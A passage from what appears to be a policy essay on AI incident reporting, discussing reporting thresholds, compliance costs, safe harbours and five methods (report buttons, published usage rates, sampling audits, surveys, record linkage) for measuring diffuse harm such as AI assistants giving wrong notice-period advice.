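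*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies a circular requirement in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Officials need a report to find out whether an incident is a sign of a wider danger, but a company may not have to report the incident unless that danger is already clear or someone has been injured.

These changes would make it easier to learn from dramatic failures, but they would do little about missing notice pay. That error is an unremarkable answer repeated to thousands of people, not a single event like a near miss. The rules on keeping data could help if they also covered a random sample of ordinary conversations.

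*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, comes closer to everyday use. It recommends mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users, starting with a narrow list of harms that officials would review regularly. Reports would go to agencies that already know the subject. A labour agency, for example, could recognise a wrong notice period immediately, while an AI authority might have to look it up.

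The California report also suggests that some duties could depend on a model's impact, such as its number of users, instead of its training cost. An impact threshold would cover a cheaply trained model once enough people relied on it.

### Costs, floods and silence

Reporting takes time, and small firms have the least to spare. US workplace safety law partly exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury records, but a similar exemption for AI reporting would narrowly exclude the firm of twelve. Reporting duties also accumulate, and Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which overlap.

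Broad reporting duties can also make important reports harder to find. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), warn that vague or sweeping rules may discourage people from reporting or produce a lot of poor-quality data. They would start by requiring reports only of narrowly defined, severe events, and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. AI-written complaints make this concern more pressing. Reviewing the reports is also expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory reporting of US cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits are likely to be far greater.

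*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites others who make the opposite argument, that authorities should receive reports of every incident because some harms look insignificant alone but are severe in total. This describes diffuse harm well, but a duty to report each case would not solve the problem of detecting it. Somebody would still have to notice the 10,000 employees' losses, and the authority would have to pick them out from many more unfounded complaints.

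Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for harm, adding to the legal reasons described earlier. Arnold and Llerena note that if a company must report only what a risk assessment reveals, and no law sets a minimum standard for it, the company has a reason to do the assessment badly or not at all.

Safe harbours address this problem but can hurt victims. If the law kept a provider's report about wrong notice periods out of court, the employee could lose her best evidence. One compromise would protect the report but not the conversations it describes.

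Most of these objections are weaker against a rule requiring providers to publish totals. A provider that released a quarterly count would not have to report each harm or name any user, and the twelve-person firm would have no forms to fill in.

### Five options for unclassified systems

To measure the harm from wrong notice periods, an authority needs to know how often employers ask the assistant about notice periods (exposure), whether employees lose pay (outcome) and whether the assistant's answer caused the loss (attribution). The table compares five ways of finding out.

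| Option | Main piece supplied | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report button in the product | Attribution | Doctors' comments on the AI scribe | Mistakes that users do not notice |
| Duty to publish usage and harm rates | Exposure | OpenAI's published figures on users in crisis | What happens after the conversation |
| Sampling audits in workplaces | Outcome and attribution | Searches of hospital files for drug reactions | Rare errors; access to small firms |
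| Repeated population surveys | Exposure, and some outcomes | US fraud surveys | Whether AI was the cause |
| Linkage to health or court records | Outcome | The Sentinel drug-safety system | People without an account |

**A report button** would attach each complaint to the exact answer and model version. It would cost little, and people already tend to take problems to the company that serves them. It would also catch some faults that automated checks miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Engineers watch those services closely, so automated checks probably miss a larger share of bad advice. But only 12% of the hospital's doctors left a comment, although they were trained to spot mistakes, and the dismissed employee would not have access to a report button.

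**A duty to publish usage and harm rates** would supply the exposure figure, which companies rarely disclose voluntarily. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they make public, and the average score for information on downstream impact was 15%, the lowest of any area. For open-weight models, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the companies hosting them could publish the number of downloads, queries or users, though these figures would leave out use on people's own computers. Outsiders would also need to check the harm rates.

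**Sampling audits** are the only one of the five options that could find unnoticed errors and trace both their causes and their results. An auditor would choose questions at random from a firm's chat history, check the answers against the law, and compare them with the letters and payslips that followed. The evidence for them is indirect. Researchers who searched hospital files found many unreported drug reactions, and the Australian child protection department discovered 100 possible uses of ChatGPT when it reviewed a unit's cases.

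The method suits common errors better than rare ones. If one question in 1,000 leads to lost pay, auditors must follow up about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. A small firm may ask only two or three such questions a year, so the auditors would need to visit more than a thousand firms. Relying on volunteers would be easier, but the employers who volunteered would probably be the more careful ones.

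**Repeated surveys** can measure use across all products, including models that send no data to their developers. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information, twice as many as in 2024. Surveys can also estimate how many victims never complain, as the Federal Trade Commission's fraud surveys did.

To count people who have not noticed a loss, researchers could survey recently dismissed workers about how long they had been employed and how much notice they received, then calculate any shortfall. But the survey would not show which employers had consulted an AI assistant.

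**Linking records** suits the detection of severe harms to users. With consent, researchers could connect people's chat histories to their medical records and see whether hospital admissions rose after heavy use. They would have to allow for the possibility that people talk to a chatbot more because they are already becoming ill. Analysing the records where they are held, as Sentinel does, would reduce the privacy risk.

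Court records are harder to use because the dismissed employee has no account to link. A tribunal could instead add a question to its forms asking whether either side relied on AI for the disputed figure. The answers would depend on people's honesty and memory, but they would give researchers something like the hospital codes that identify drugs as a cause of illness.

Combining two of these methods would also help an authority estimate how many cases go unreported. Suppose a provider publishes that employers asked 10 million questions about notice periods in a year, and auditors follow up a random 3,000 and find three employees who lost pay. The best estimate is that 10,000 employees lost pay, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2,000 to 29,000. An authority that had received 12 complaints could estimate that it hears of about one case in 800, with a range from one in 170 to one in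 2,400.
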